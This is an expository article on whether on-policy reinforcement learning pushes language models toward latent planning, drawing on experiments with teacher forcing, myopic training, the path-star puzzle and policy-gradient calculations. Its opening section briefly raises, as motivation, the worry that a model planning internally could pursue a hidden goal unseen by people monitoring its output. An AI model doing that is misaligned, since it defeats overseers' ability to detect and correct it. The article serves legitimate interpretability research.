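# On-policy reinforcement learning and the pressure on language models to plan ahead

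## The conjecture and the terms it uses

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model takes in the tokens so far (the prefix) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For most of its training, the model predicts each next token in text that people have written. Some models then go through on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model writes the text itself, a person or a program scores the result, and the training makes the choices that scored well more probable.

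A language model plans ahead if it settles on a later word and chooses the words before it to suit. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3, a family of openly available models, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and found that planning grows with size but is still immature at 14 billion. In their conclusion, they suggest that planning appears so late mainly because different kinds, such as planning for an article and planning for a rhyme, need different machinery. A model therefore has to learn the skill case by case, and may do so only once it has run out of simpler ways to predict better. They also suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to prepare for a word such as *an*, the training text supplies the *an* anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Models that do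 have to deal with the results of poor planning, such as those trained with on-policy reinforcement learning, "may thus face more pressure to plan".

Hanna and Ameisen state the conjecture in two sentences, as a hypothesis they did not test, and their next paragraph opens with "Whatever the reasons behind this". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* was a poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but none of its experiments isolates reinforcement learning, so its acceptance is not evidence for the conjecture. The conjecture still matters because a model that plans without writing the plan down could pursue a hidden goal while people who monitor its output see nothing odd, which is the concern that led Hanna and Ameisen to study planning. If reinforcement learning encourages such planning, reassuring results from models trained with little reinforcement learning may not apply to models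 trained with a lot.

### Training on text that others wrote

For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the next-token loss is

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to the token that really came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum small. The prefix after the bar is always the true one from the data, whatever the model would have written in its place, and this is what the term teacher forcing means. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the same objective with the sign turned round, and they complain that people run two things together under the name of next-token prediction. Teacher forcing is a way of training. Autoregression is the way a model produces text when somebody uses it, and there the prefix contains the model's own earlier output.

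In one of Hanna and Ameisen's test sentences, *Someone who handles financial records is an accountant*, teacher forcing rewards foresight by a fair amount, but a bad guess at the article raises the loss only at that position. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model has not anticipated the noun and predicts the article from general frequency, giving *a* 80% and *an* 20%. Its loss at the article is −ln 0.2, about 1.6. A model that has anticipated *accountant* and gives *an* 90% has a loss of about 0.1. At the next position both models get the same prefix, ending in *an*, and the one that guessed badly can now use the article to help predict the noun.

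Hanna and Ameisen take from Bachmann and Nagarajan the idea that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the true prefix lets a model fit the later tokens of an answer by shortcuts, after which the model learns nothing more from those tokens about the plan for the whole answer. They demonstrate this on the path-star task, a small path-finding puzzle. They attribute the problem to the loss of useful training signal, while Hanna and Ameisen stress that the model doesn't face the consequences of its own choices.

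Pre-training is teacher forcing on a vast body of text, and it produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it is given, which limits its usefulness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

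Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on chosen example answers. These examples differ from random web pages, but SFT still uses teacher forcing, because at every step the model gets the true prefix and predicts one token. Lambert therefore describes SFT as a per-token update.

### Training on the model's own output

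In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever picks an action in each state. A language model is a policy in this sense, with the prefix as the state and the next token as the action. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts post-training methods by the source of the text they learn from. In on-policy learning, the current model has just produced the text. In off-policy learning, the text comes from any other source, such as human demonstrations, a stronger model's solutions, or even the same model's output from an earlier stage.

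One complete sequence that the model samples during training is a rollout. Each rollout gets a reward, commonly a single number for the whole thing: 1 if the mathematical answer is right or the code passes its tests, 0 if not. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward,

J = E[R(x, y)], with y ∼ p(· | x)

that is, the average reward R over prompts x and over responses y that the model itself has sampled. The model enters this formula at a different place. In the next-token loss the texts stay fixed, and training changes only the probabilities the model gives them. Here training also changes which texts turn up. Zhao and colleagues point out that each token the model picks becomes part of its next prefix, so a small change in one choice can send everything after it in another direction.

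In the accountant example, a model that samples *a* after *financial records is* has to continue from *a*. It can write *a accountant*, which is wrong, or settle for *a bookkeeper*. If this lowers the reward for the finished rollout, training can make the early *a* less probable because of what came later. This is delayed credit. Next-token loss has no counterpart to it, because the model never samples a continuation during that training, so there is no later sampled failure that could change the probability of the article.

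On-policy reinforcement learning is only one part of post-training, and confusing the two makes the evidence easy to misread. Lambert divides post-training into SFT, preference fine-tuning (which fits a model to human judgements of which answer is better) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. Developers often apply all three in turn, so a chat model may differ from its base model in several ways, only some of which come from training on its own rollouts.

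### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation with two effects. They use "representation" to mean a pattern in the activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an output.

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce a particular token or concept at some point after the very next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that fits that token or concept.

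In the accountant sentence, a model that plans has a representation of *accountant* active by the time it reaches *is*. That representation causes the model to output *accountant* two tokens later (the forward condition) and *an* before it (the backward condition). Both conditions are causal, so testing them requires intervening on the network. Researchers switch the representation off and check whether *an* becomes less likely.

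A model can easily meet the forward condition alone. Hanna and Ameisen give the example *The capital of Texas is Austin*. The model may well have a representation of Austin ready at the word *Texas*, and removing it may well stop *Austin* from appearing. But *is* would have come next anyway, because predicting it doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas. The early representation of Austin therefore didn't affect the word in between.

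*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, an abstract on the NeurIPS website that shares much of its wording with the later paper, calls the definition "stringent", and it is deliberately so. Much of the earlier work relied on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read some property from the activations. If a probe could tell from the activations at one point what the model would write several words later, some researchers took this as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but nobody would say that it plans. Probes are also known to pick up information that the network carries but never uses.

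That last possibility has been observed. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had models complete rhyming couplets and trained probes on the activations at the line break, before the second line begins. In the largest models of all three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), the probes predicted the coming rhyme far better there than at later positions. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the replacement had almost no effect on the output, even though probes could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. These two models continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

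Other groups have arrived at similar two-part definitions. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, contrast planning with improvisation. Given the line *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*, an improvising model writes word by word and finds a rhyme only at the end, while a planning model represents *rabbit* from the start and generates words that lead to it. Their test suppresses the early representation of the later word. The model counts as planning only if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later word no longer appears. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use "forward" and "backward" much as Hanna and Ameisen do, but they allow the goal to be a family of rhymes and count backward planning as successful if the intermediate words make the goal more likely.

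Nainani and colleagues require only that the words in between change, whereas the other two definitions also require those words to suit the goal. This difference is one reason to be careful when comparing headline findings. Maar and colleagues report planning in models from 1 billion parameters up, and Nainani and colleagues find none in Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet, but the two studies used different tests as well as different models.

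The discussion so far concerns latent planning, in which the plan stays in the model's activations. In written planning, the model sets the plan out in its own text, for instance in the chain of thought that many current models write before they answer. Suppose a model first writes that the word is *accountant* and takes *an*, and then writes the sentence. The plan is now in the prefix, where the model can use it, so no activation has to represent a word that hasn't been written yet. An outcome reward that checks only the final answer would be the same for either kind of planning. Hanna and Ameisen wrote about latent planning, so "plan" in their conjecture most naturally means the latent kind, though they note that researchers have studied written planning more.

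### Three claims inside the conjecture

There is a lot packed into that "thus". It helps to pull apart three claims, since each could hold or fail without the others:

- Teacher forcing puts only weak pressure on a model to plan.
- On-policy reward puts more pressure on it.
- Models trained with on-policy reward do in fact plan more.

Hanna and Ameisen do not define pressure. A workable reading is the reduction in loss or increase in reward that a model gets from planning, compared with the best it could do without planning.

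Teacher forcing arguably already demands foresight. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over whole texts breaks down into next-token probabilities. A perfect predictor would have to give *an* the combined probability of all the continuations that begin with it, which would be hard to get right without considering the nouns that might follow. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) relies on a formal result of this kind by Blondel and colleagues and concludes that next-token training should in principle amount to training in planning over whole sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that the chain rule shows what a next-token predictor can represent, not what training will find. That seems right, but it leaves open how often a shortcut is good enough in ordinary text. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time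 Planning* also lends the conjecture some support, because it attributes the shortfall in planning to a mismatch between the human text that models learn from and the text they generate, and on-policy training trains models on the text they generate.

It is less clear than the conjecture suggests that on-policy reward puts more pressure on a model to plan than teacher forcing does. Teacher forcing gives a signal at every token, while an outcome reward is one number for a rollout that may run to thousands of tokens. The reward also has to depend on what planning would improve. A grader that checks only the final number in a mathematical answer gives no reward for a well-chosen article. Many slips are also easy to repair, as *a bookkeeper* shows. When Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the wrong article, even the best model continued with the intended noun in only 30 to 40% of cases.

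The claim about what trained models do is the most directly testable, but also the one for which a positive result is easiest to misread. Even if the pressure to plan is real, a model might respond by writing its plans out, avoiding sentences that need foresight, or getting better at recovering from mistakes. A model might also plan more after post-training because of the example answers in its SFT data, with reinforcement learning contributing nothing. An experiment would have to hold the rest of the training fixed to connect more planning with on-policy reward.

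## What teacher forcing rewards and where it fails

The conjecture starts from the claim that teacher forcing puts only weak pressure on a model to plan. Experimental results on this claim seem at first to conflict. In some experiments, next-token training leads a network to compute things well before it needs them, while in others the same kind of training fails completely on a small puzzle that requires foresight for a single decision.

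### Later errors and earlier computations

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, repeats the same computation at every token of its input. Each time, it produces a prediction of the next token, along with hidden states, which are intermediate numbers that the network can use at later positions through its attention mechanism. Teacher forcing scores only the predictions, so it isn't obvious why a model would keep anything in its hidden states for later use. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) investigates why models do.

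They begin with the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters to lower the loss. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, and pretend for a moment that every position i has its own copy of the parameters, θᵢ. In reality all positions share one set, so the full gradient adds up the contributions of the copies:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with i running over all positions and j from i to the end

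The sum over j starts at i because a position can influence only itself and later positions. The term with j = i improves the prediction at position i, while the terms with j > i adjust the computation at position i to improve later predictions. Next-token training already includes these cross-position terms because they follow from the chain rule.

In *Someone who handles financial records is an accountant*, the gradient from the loss at *accountant* flows back to the computation at *financial*, so training strengthens whatever hidden states there make the noun easier to predict. This resembles delayed credit, except that the gradient passes only through the hidden states, never through the choice of *an*. A later error can therefore change what the model computes at earlier positions, but it can't lower the probability of an earlier word for having led to that error.

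Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for hidden states that turn out to be useful later. Under pre-caching, the network computes something at one position only because it will be useful at a later one. Under the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the network computes only what helps the present prediction, and this happens to help later ones too. If the hidden state at *financial* encodes that the sentence is about bookkeeping, the model will predict *records* better, and the same information remains available when it reaches the noun.

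To tell the explanations apart, Wu and colleagues trained networks without the cross-position gradient terms, a method they call myopic training. Later positions still read the earlier hidden states, but no gradient flows back from them, so training never changes those states to help later predictions. The myopia gap is the lowest loss a network can reach under this restriction minus the lowest loss it can reach without it. A large gap means that good performance depends on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches a solution of the right kind, but only under assumptions, such as strong convexity, that real neural networks don't satisfy. In practice, the difference in loss between a myopic training run and an ordinary one is an estimate of the gap.

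### How much preparation the training produces

Wu and colleagues first built a task where preparing helps. The network reads 64 random numbers, each with a switch that is on with probability p. The right answer at each position is the current number if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers x if it is on. The network never needs the sine of the current number to answer at that position, but it can compute and store it there, then add up ten stored values when a switch is on. A network that hasn't prepared must compute ten sines at once in a single layer, which is much harder for a small model.

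Two-layer transformers learned to prepare for later positions under ordinary training. At p = 0.1, they reached a normalized loss of 0.016, compared with 0.97 under myopic training and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. The result held at p = 0.01, where preparation is rarely useful because a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being used at a later position. Ordinary training still reached 0.096 there, compared with 1.10 for myopic training. Linear probes also found the sine of the current number in the first layer of the ordinary model. The usual worry that a probe computes the feature itself applies less here, because x and sin(10x) have practically no linear correlation.

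Multiplication is a less artificial case. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on ten million products of numbers with up to eight digits. When the first number had three digits or fewer, ordinary and myopic training did equally well. For four-digit numbers times eight-digit numbers, the ordinary model got 99% of the answers exactly right and the myopic model got 26%.

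They also padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of either five or ten digits. The extra zeros carry no information and are trivial to predict, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved, getting 99% of five-by-five-digit products right, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. Plain next-token training had apparently taught the ordinary model to work on the answer while processing the zeros.

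The result was much weaker for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context without pre-caching. To measure how much the ordinary model gives up on the present token to help predict later ones, they trained a second network to predict only the present token, using the ordinary model's frozen hidden states for the past. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. At this size, breadcrumbs therefore explain most of the benefit of context, and the ordinary model gives up very little on the present token.

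The gap appears to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training on Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the difference in loss increased with size, and they call pre-caching "non-negligible" in the largest model. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 comparison. Training the bigger Pythia models from scratch would have taken more data than they used, so they started from published checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training. The myopic runs therefore started with any pre-caching the checkpoints contained, and the difference between the runs may not be close to the myopia gap as they define it. All the passages were again 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation over longer stretches.

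Pre-caching and planning overlap less than the title *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* suggests. A stored sine is preparation, but it doesn't affect what the network outputs in the meantime, so it would fail Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition. Some planning also needs no pre-caching. If a model represents *accountant* at the word *is*, it predicts *an* better, which lowers the loss at that same position, so myopic training would reward it too. The gap, small in GPT-2 and larger in Pythia, is therefore not evidence of whether models of either size plan for articles. The safest conclusion from these experiments is that teacher forcing can train a network to compute things in advance, and does so readily when a task requires it.

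### One hard choice in an easy puzzle

Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star task also requires work in advance. A path-star graph has several separate arms running out from a centre. The model gets a list of the connections in random order, the centre, and a goal at the tip of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a small example with three arms. They all start at the centre, node 4, and run 4→8→2→7, 4→5→10→6 and 4→9→1→3. The model is given only the nine individual connections (4→8, 8→2 and so on), in shuffled order. The goal is 7, so the correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

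A person would probably start from the goal, 7, and work backwards. The only connection into 7 comes from 2, and the only connection into 2 comes from 8. The connection into 8 comes from 4, the centre, so the first step must be to 8. The model has to work this out before it writes 8, because three connections lead out from the centre (to 8, 5 and 9) and nothing in the list marks one as better than the others.

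When the model is trained on the same answer with teacher forcing, the true prefix already contains 8 by the time the model has to predict the node after it. The model can find the connection that starts with 8, which is 8→2, and copy the 2. For the next node, it can find the connection that starts with 2 and copy the 7. Neither step requires knowing where the path is going. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. With the cheat, the loss at the later nodes falls to almost zero. At the first node after the centre, the model can only guess among three nodes, so its loss there is ln 3, or about 1.1.

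That first node still has its own loss, which looking ahead would remove, but training doesn't find this solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the solution is a chain of look-ups, and that the model could have learned the links one at a time from the later nodes in the answer. Once the cheat has fitted those nodes, they provide no further training signal. The model is left with a single right-or-wrong signal at the first node, and a chain with one faulty link usually produces an answer as wrong as a chain with no correct links. If the network has C candidate operations for each of l steps, it may have to search Cˡ combinations, which is 10,000 for ten candidates and four steps.

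They admit that the path-star task is a somewhat awkward example of this. Every link in its chain is the same operation, so a network biased towards repeating one operation would have only the ten candidates to try. A network might also find the answer easily if the path is very short, or if the network has already practised path-finding with the steps spelled out. The argument about search explains why learning could be this hard, but experiments are needed to establish whether it is.

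### Accuracies at chance

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models: a small transformer from scratch, the pre-trained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network that doesn't use attention. Each trained on 200,000 graphs and then met new graphs of exactly the same shape, with node labels drawn from the same hundred numbers. On all but the largest graph, the models fitted their training data and still did no better on new graphs than a model that picks an arm at random and follows it to the end. The figures for GPT-2 Large, in per cent of paths (or first nodes) exactly right, are typical:

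| Arms, and nodes per path | Random guess | Teacher forcing | First node only | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

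Two checks suggest that the models use the cheat. When Bachmann and Nagarajan put a random neighbour of the centre in the prefix, the models followed that arm outwards, whether or not it led to the goal, in at least 95.9% of cases on every graph except the one with 20 arms. When the prefix contained the correct first node, the small transformer almost always completed the path, even when it was 40 nodes long.

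The second check matters because people often object to next-token prediction on the separate grounds that small errors lead to more errors. A model that errs on 1% of tokens has only about a 13% chance of producing a 200-token answer with no errors. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) restates the argument about the weak signal for the early decision and adds this kind of cascade as a further consequence. In the path-star task, errors hardly cascade, since the model makes one mistake at the first opportunity and then follows the wrong path without further error.

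The column for the first node alone comes from a version of the task where Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path from the answer. GPT-2 Large still guessed the first node, even though it had nothing left to cheat on. The cheat evidently does harm by letting the model predict the rest of the answer without learning what might have helped it choose the first node, rather than by interfering with a choice it would otherwise learn to make.

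### Taking the true prefix away

If that diagnosis is right, a model should learn the task once the true prefix no longer gives the later nodes away. In teacherless training, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer in the model's input with a row of identical dummy tokens, and kept the real nodes as the targets. The model has to produce every node from the graph, the centre and the goal. Copying from the previous node no longer works, because the previous node isn't there. (The method is a relative of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several coming tokens at once.)

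With teacherless training, GPT-2 Large went from guessing to at least 97.8% accuracy on four of the six graphs tested, including one with two arms and ten nodes per path. On the other two its accuracy was zero, probably because the teacherless objective was so hard that the model could not fit the training data. The small transformer succeeded only on the easiest graph, and Mamba succeeded on none. Where teacherless training worked, the same network learned the choice it had failed to learn under teacher forcing.

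The teacherless model also seems to learn the path in the expected order. On the graph with five arms, it reached high accuracy on the later nodes first, then on the earlier ones. In Frydenlund's example, the model would learn that 2 comes before 7, then that 8 comes before 2, and would learn the first node last. Bachmann and Nagarajan infer that a successful teacherless model has the whole path in its hidden states before it outputs the first node. That would be a strong form of latent planning, but their evidence is the order of learning, not an intervention on the hidden states.

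The other fix was to keep teacher forcing but reverse the answer, so that the model writes 7, 2, 8, 4. Each node has exactly one predecessor, so no step involves a choice. GPT-2 Large got at least 99.6% on every graph, and the small transformer and Mamba did almost as well except on the graph with 20 arms. This shows that the networks can learn the look-ups and that the order of the answer was the obstacle. It doesn't show planning, because the reversed task doesn't require any. The result also suggests a workaround that language models now use all the time, which is to write a draft before the answer. A model that drafts the path backwards and then writes it forwards can find each node with one look-up. Bachmann and Nagarajan connect this to chain of thought, and wonder how anyone would supply such a draft for a less structured task such as writing a story.

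A milder version of the same pattern appeared in three-digit addition. The small transformer did learn the task with the standard format, but it needed fewer examples with teacherless training, and fewer still when it wrote the digits of the sum in reverse.

### Is teacher forcing the culprit?

Frydenlund investigated which features of the task make it so hard. He used smaller transformers, two million training samples, paths of five nodes, and two to five arms. He repeated each experiment 11 times because success often depended on the random starting point. He reproduced the original result: no run learned the task in its standard form, and every run learned the reversed one.

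Frydenlund then made the list of connections easier to read. In the original task the connections come in random order, so 8→2 may be far from 2→7. When he kept the connections of each arm together and in sequence, and shuffled only the arms, all 11 runs with two arms succeeded under ordinary teacher forcing. With three arms 4 runs succeeded, and with four or five arms only 1. When he placed the centre and goal before the graph instead of after it, every run succeeded at every size. A standard language model reads from left to right, so in the original layout it has to process the whole graph before it reaches the tokens that identify the centre and goal.

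This is a real qualification, but a smaller one than readers might infer from the success rates. With the arms in order, a model can find the goal in the list and jump back a fixed number of places to the first node, without tracing the chain link by link. Frydenlund points out that such a solution takes a constant number of layers, however long the path. When he shuffled the individual connections again, every run failed, even with the question first.

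The cases in which models learned the fully shuffled task are more telling. Frydenlund noticed that each graph in the training data appears with only one goal, so a model can fit the data through accidental associations unrelated to the goal. He added samples that pair the same graph with a different goal. He also tried an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions and another part writes the answer from left to right. With both changes, 1 in 11 runs succeeded on graphs with two arms and 3 in 11 on graphs with three. Adding another sample per graph raised the figure for three arms to 5 in 11, but no run succeeded with four or five arms.

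These models trained with teacher forcing on the answer in its normal order. They could use the cheat on every later node, and a few of them learned the first node anyway. So the signal from the goal alone can be enough, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument must be wrong if it means that the first node becomes impossible to learn. The weaker reading, that the first node becomes very hard to learn, fits the results fairly well. Most of these runs failed, and the standard left-to-right model (the decoder-only design of GPT-2 and most chatbots) never learned the shuffled task in any of Frydenlund's experiments. He proved that such a model can represent a solution by writing one in RASP, a programming language whose programs correspond to transformers, but as he says, such a proof doesn't mean that training will find it.

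The only model that solved the shuffled task reliably was an encoder-only transformer, which reads the graph and answer together in both directions. It learns by filling in randomly hidden nodes. With extra goals per graph and more layers, all 11 runs succeeded on graphs with two, three and five arms, and 10 of 11 succeeded on graphs with four. Some of the answer's true nodes stay visible during this training, so Frydenlund counts it as teacher forcing in a shuffled order. He concludes that teacher forcing fails on this task specifically when combined with a left-to-right model. This narrows the problem, but it remains relevant because developers pre-train most large language models with that combination.

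*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) approaches the task through the order in which models learn to predict tokens. The chain rule of probability lets us factor a sequence in any order, but left-to-right training teaches a model only one. The paper connects this to the reversal curse, in which a model can learn "A is B" but fail to get from B to A. In a simple memory test with key-value pairs, the paper's left-to-right models recalled every value when given its key but no key when given its value.

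Their remedy is factorization-agnostic training, in which the model learns to predict any part of a sequence from any other part. In their main version, training hides a randomly chosen share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and the model fills them in. On a path-star task where guessing gives 50%, left-to-right training scored 50%, training on sequences in both directions scored 49%, and this method scored 100%. Training on reversed paths did work for Bachmann and Nagarajan, but their model also wrote its answer backwards when they tested it. Learning to predict backwards apparently does little to help a model write forwards unless its training connects the two.

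Kitouni and colleagues used a different architecture for their masked method than for left-to-right training, which could have explained the difference, but they report consistent results when all methods share an architecture. They also acknowledge that predicting a distant word from scattered fragments is much harder than predicting the next one, and that their models took longer to generalize.

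### Weak pressure or failed learning

None of the repairs trains a model on its own output. Teacherless training, reversed paths, extra goals per graph and random masking all use fixed data with known answers, so the path-star models didn't fail for lack of training on their own mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan's result therefore supports the conjecture less directly than its role in Hanna and Ameisen's argument suggests. It shows that a correct prefix can let a model avoid looking ahead, but not that the model would look ahead if it had written the prefix itself. A path-star model that has written a wrong first node can go on copying from that node as easily as from a correct one.

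The task puts strong pressure on a model to plan, if pressure means what the model would gain from planning. With ten arms, a model that looks ahead lowers its loss by ln 10, or about 2.3, compared with one that guesses, and no shortcut that works on new graphs achieves any of that reduction. The model fails to learn to plan because no series of small improvements leads from guessing to a complete chain of look-ups. This matters for the rest of the conjecture because a training method could increase the reward for planning and still leave a model stuck, while another could help the model learn by teaching the steps separately, without changing the reward.

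It is unclear how often ordinary text resembles the puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan think that stories may resemble it. In their example, a man turns against his friend and is later revealed to be a double agent. The author had to decide on the secret before writing the betrayal, but a model in training can predict the ending from the earlier events in its prefix, so it may never learn to plan the twist. They call this a conjecture and did not test it. They also say they have not shown the failure in very large models, and that it may not extend to ordinary text. Frydenlund doubts that it extends much beyond tasks in which a model must rebuild a graph from shuffled pieces.

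There are reasons to side with Frydenlund, at least on short-range planning. A model choosing between *a* and *an* has to look one word ahead, which corresponds to the very short paths that Bachmann and Nagarajan themselves expect to be learnable. Text also contains many partial clues. A model with only a vague idea of the coming noun predicts the article a little better than one with no idea, so training can reward gradual progress, whereas in the path-star task completing half a chain of look-ups doesn't improve the prediction. Teacher forcing looks most likely to fail on plans with many dependent steps and no reward for partial success, though the failure comes from how little information the training signal provides about the steps, not from a limit on what a next-token predictor can do.

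Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that reinforcement learning would help with such plans. They argue that its gradients amount to teacher forcing on an answer the model has generated itself, and that it is unclear how a model would ever find the right plan if it gives that plan almost no probability. Their own puzzle is easier in this respect, since a guess reaches the goal once in every two, five or ten attempts. But the reward for a finished path would only show whether the first node was right, and teacher forcing already gives the model the correct first node every time.

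## What changes when a model is trained on its own output

Bachmann and Nagarajan remark that the gradients of reinforcement learning amount to teacher forcing on a generated answer. This is nearly true mathematically, because the two gradients share most of their terms. Deriving the reinforcement learning gradient shows where they differ. It also shows that Hanna and Ameisen's phrase about models that "suffer the consequences of their poor planning" refers to two separate changes.

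### From a score to a change in each word

For a single prompt x, the expected reward J is a sum over every response y the model could write:

J = Σ p(y | x) R(x, y), summed over all y

Nobody can list all the responses, but a standard identity turns the gradient of this sum into an average over samples. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇log p(y | x)], with y sampled from the model

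The probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. We can also subtract a constant b from the reward without changing the average. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the extra term averages to zero. The result is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[(R(x, y) − b) Σₜ ∇log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

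In practice, one training step goes like this:

1. The model samples several responses to the same prompt.
2. A program or a person scores each response.
3. The training code subtracts the average score. What remains is an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better a response did than the model's usual attempt.
4. The code adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of every token in the responses that beat the average, and to lower it in those that fell short.

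The choice of average affects noise. As Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, averaging over all prompts would mix easy problems with hard ones, so GRPO averages only over responses to the same prompt. PPO and GRPO may take several steps on one batch of rollouts. After the first step, the batch comes from a slightly outdated version of the model, and the code corrects for this with the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

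Teacher forcing on a text y follows the same sum, Σₜ ∇log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), but the text comes from the data instead of the model, and the sum is always multiplied by 1 instead of a number that depends on the reward. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the average reward isn't subtracted, reinforcement learning becomes supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successes.

### Own prefixes and delayed credit

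When the model writes the text, the prefixes contain its own mistakes. In the accountant sentence, it practices continuing from *financial records is a* and can learn that *bookkeeper* fits there. This helps the model continue after a bad article but doesn't train it to avoid one.

The multiplier supplies the reason, through delayed credit: if sentences with *a* tend to score below average, training makes *a* itself less likely.

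Either change can occur without the other. If an editor marks the best next word at every position in text the model has written, and the model trains on those marks, it learns from its own prefixes. But the mark at the article depends on the editor's judgement, not on how the model's sentence turned out. If the model instead trains on sentences that a different model wrote, each with a score for the whole sentence, an early *a* in a low-scoring sentence becomes less likely, even though the model has never had to continue from an *a* of its own.

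Delayed credit is the part of on-policy training that can reward planning directly, because a plan's benefit comes after the words it shapes. The policy gradient also contains the cross-position gradients that teacher forcing provides, multiplied by the advantage. If a representation of *accountant* at the word *is* makes both *an* and *accountant* more probable, a successful rollout strengthens that representation through the gradients from both words.

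### The accountant sentence in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes *an* with probability 0.3 and *a* with probability 0.7. After *an* it finishes the sentence acceptably 95% of the time. After *a* it succeeds 40% of the time, when it settles for *a bookkeeper*. The mean reward is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.565

The advantage of *an* is therefore 0.95 − 0.565 = 0.385, and that of *a* is 0.40 − 0.565 = −0.165.

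A model gives each possible token a raw score, its logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Raising the logit of *an* by a small amount changes log p(*an*) by 0.7 times that amount and log p(*a*) by −0.3 times that amount. There are four kinds of rollout, and each pushes on the logit of *an* in its own way:

| Rollout | Share of rollouts | Reward minus mean | Push on the logit of *an* | Share × push |
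|---|---|---|---|---|
| *an*, success | 0.285 | +0.435 | +0.305 | +0.087 |
| *an*, failure | 0.015 | −0.565 | −0.396 | −0.006 |
| *a*, success | 0.280 | +0.435 | −0.131 | −0.037 |
| *a*, failure | 0.420 | −0.565 | +0.170 | +0.071 |

The average push is about 0.12. Successful sentences with *a bookkeeper* work against it, because they make the wrong article more likely.

Teacher forcing on a text that contains *an* pushes the same logit by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, about six times as hard as reinforcement learning does. The comparison isn't exact, because one gradient is in units of reward and the other in units of log probability, and developers choose a different step size for each. Some implementations divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.5 here, which would raise the reinforcement learning push to 0.23. If some writers use *a bookkeeper* and only 60% of the texts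 have *an*, the average push from teacher forcing falls to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. None of this suggests that reinforcement learning pushes the key word harder than teacher forcing does.

The difference grows as the model gets worse. If the model writes *an* only 1% of the time, the push from reinforcement learning falls to about 0.005, because the model rarely produces the better article. The push from teacher forcing rises to 0.99.

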